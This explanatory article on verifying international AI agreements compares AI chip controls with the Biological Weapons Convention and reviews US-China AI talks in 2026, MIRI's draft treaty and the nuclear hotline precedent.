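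The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections, partly because they might expose companies' secrets while still missing violations.

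AI chips, like the equipment in a biological laboratory, can do both legal and illegal work, whereas a banned missile has no innocent use. AI companies would also worry that inspections could expose their secrets. But laboratory equipment is cheap and common, while the best AI chips come from a few factories, so counting chips would be more like counting missiles. An AI agreement could probably be verified better than the ban on biological weapons, provided that inspections began before large stocks of unregistered chips built up and didn't end after 13 years.

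### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue." Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), so the talks aren't only about superintelligence in the usual sense.

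The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to share methods for testing models. Their dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that two days before Trump and Xi met again in November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

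At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as Bessent later said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both promises are useful, but neither includes a limit on training, a way to count chips or a penalty. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting.

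Wider agreements look less likely. Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, but Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, but neither can make binding rules.

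The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3, and require monitoring of any cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. No government seems to have endorsed it.

An incident channel can still lead to further agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their nuclear hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, though they didn't limit how many long-range missiles they had until 1972.
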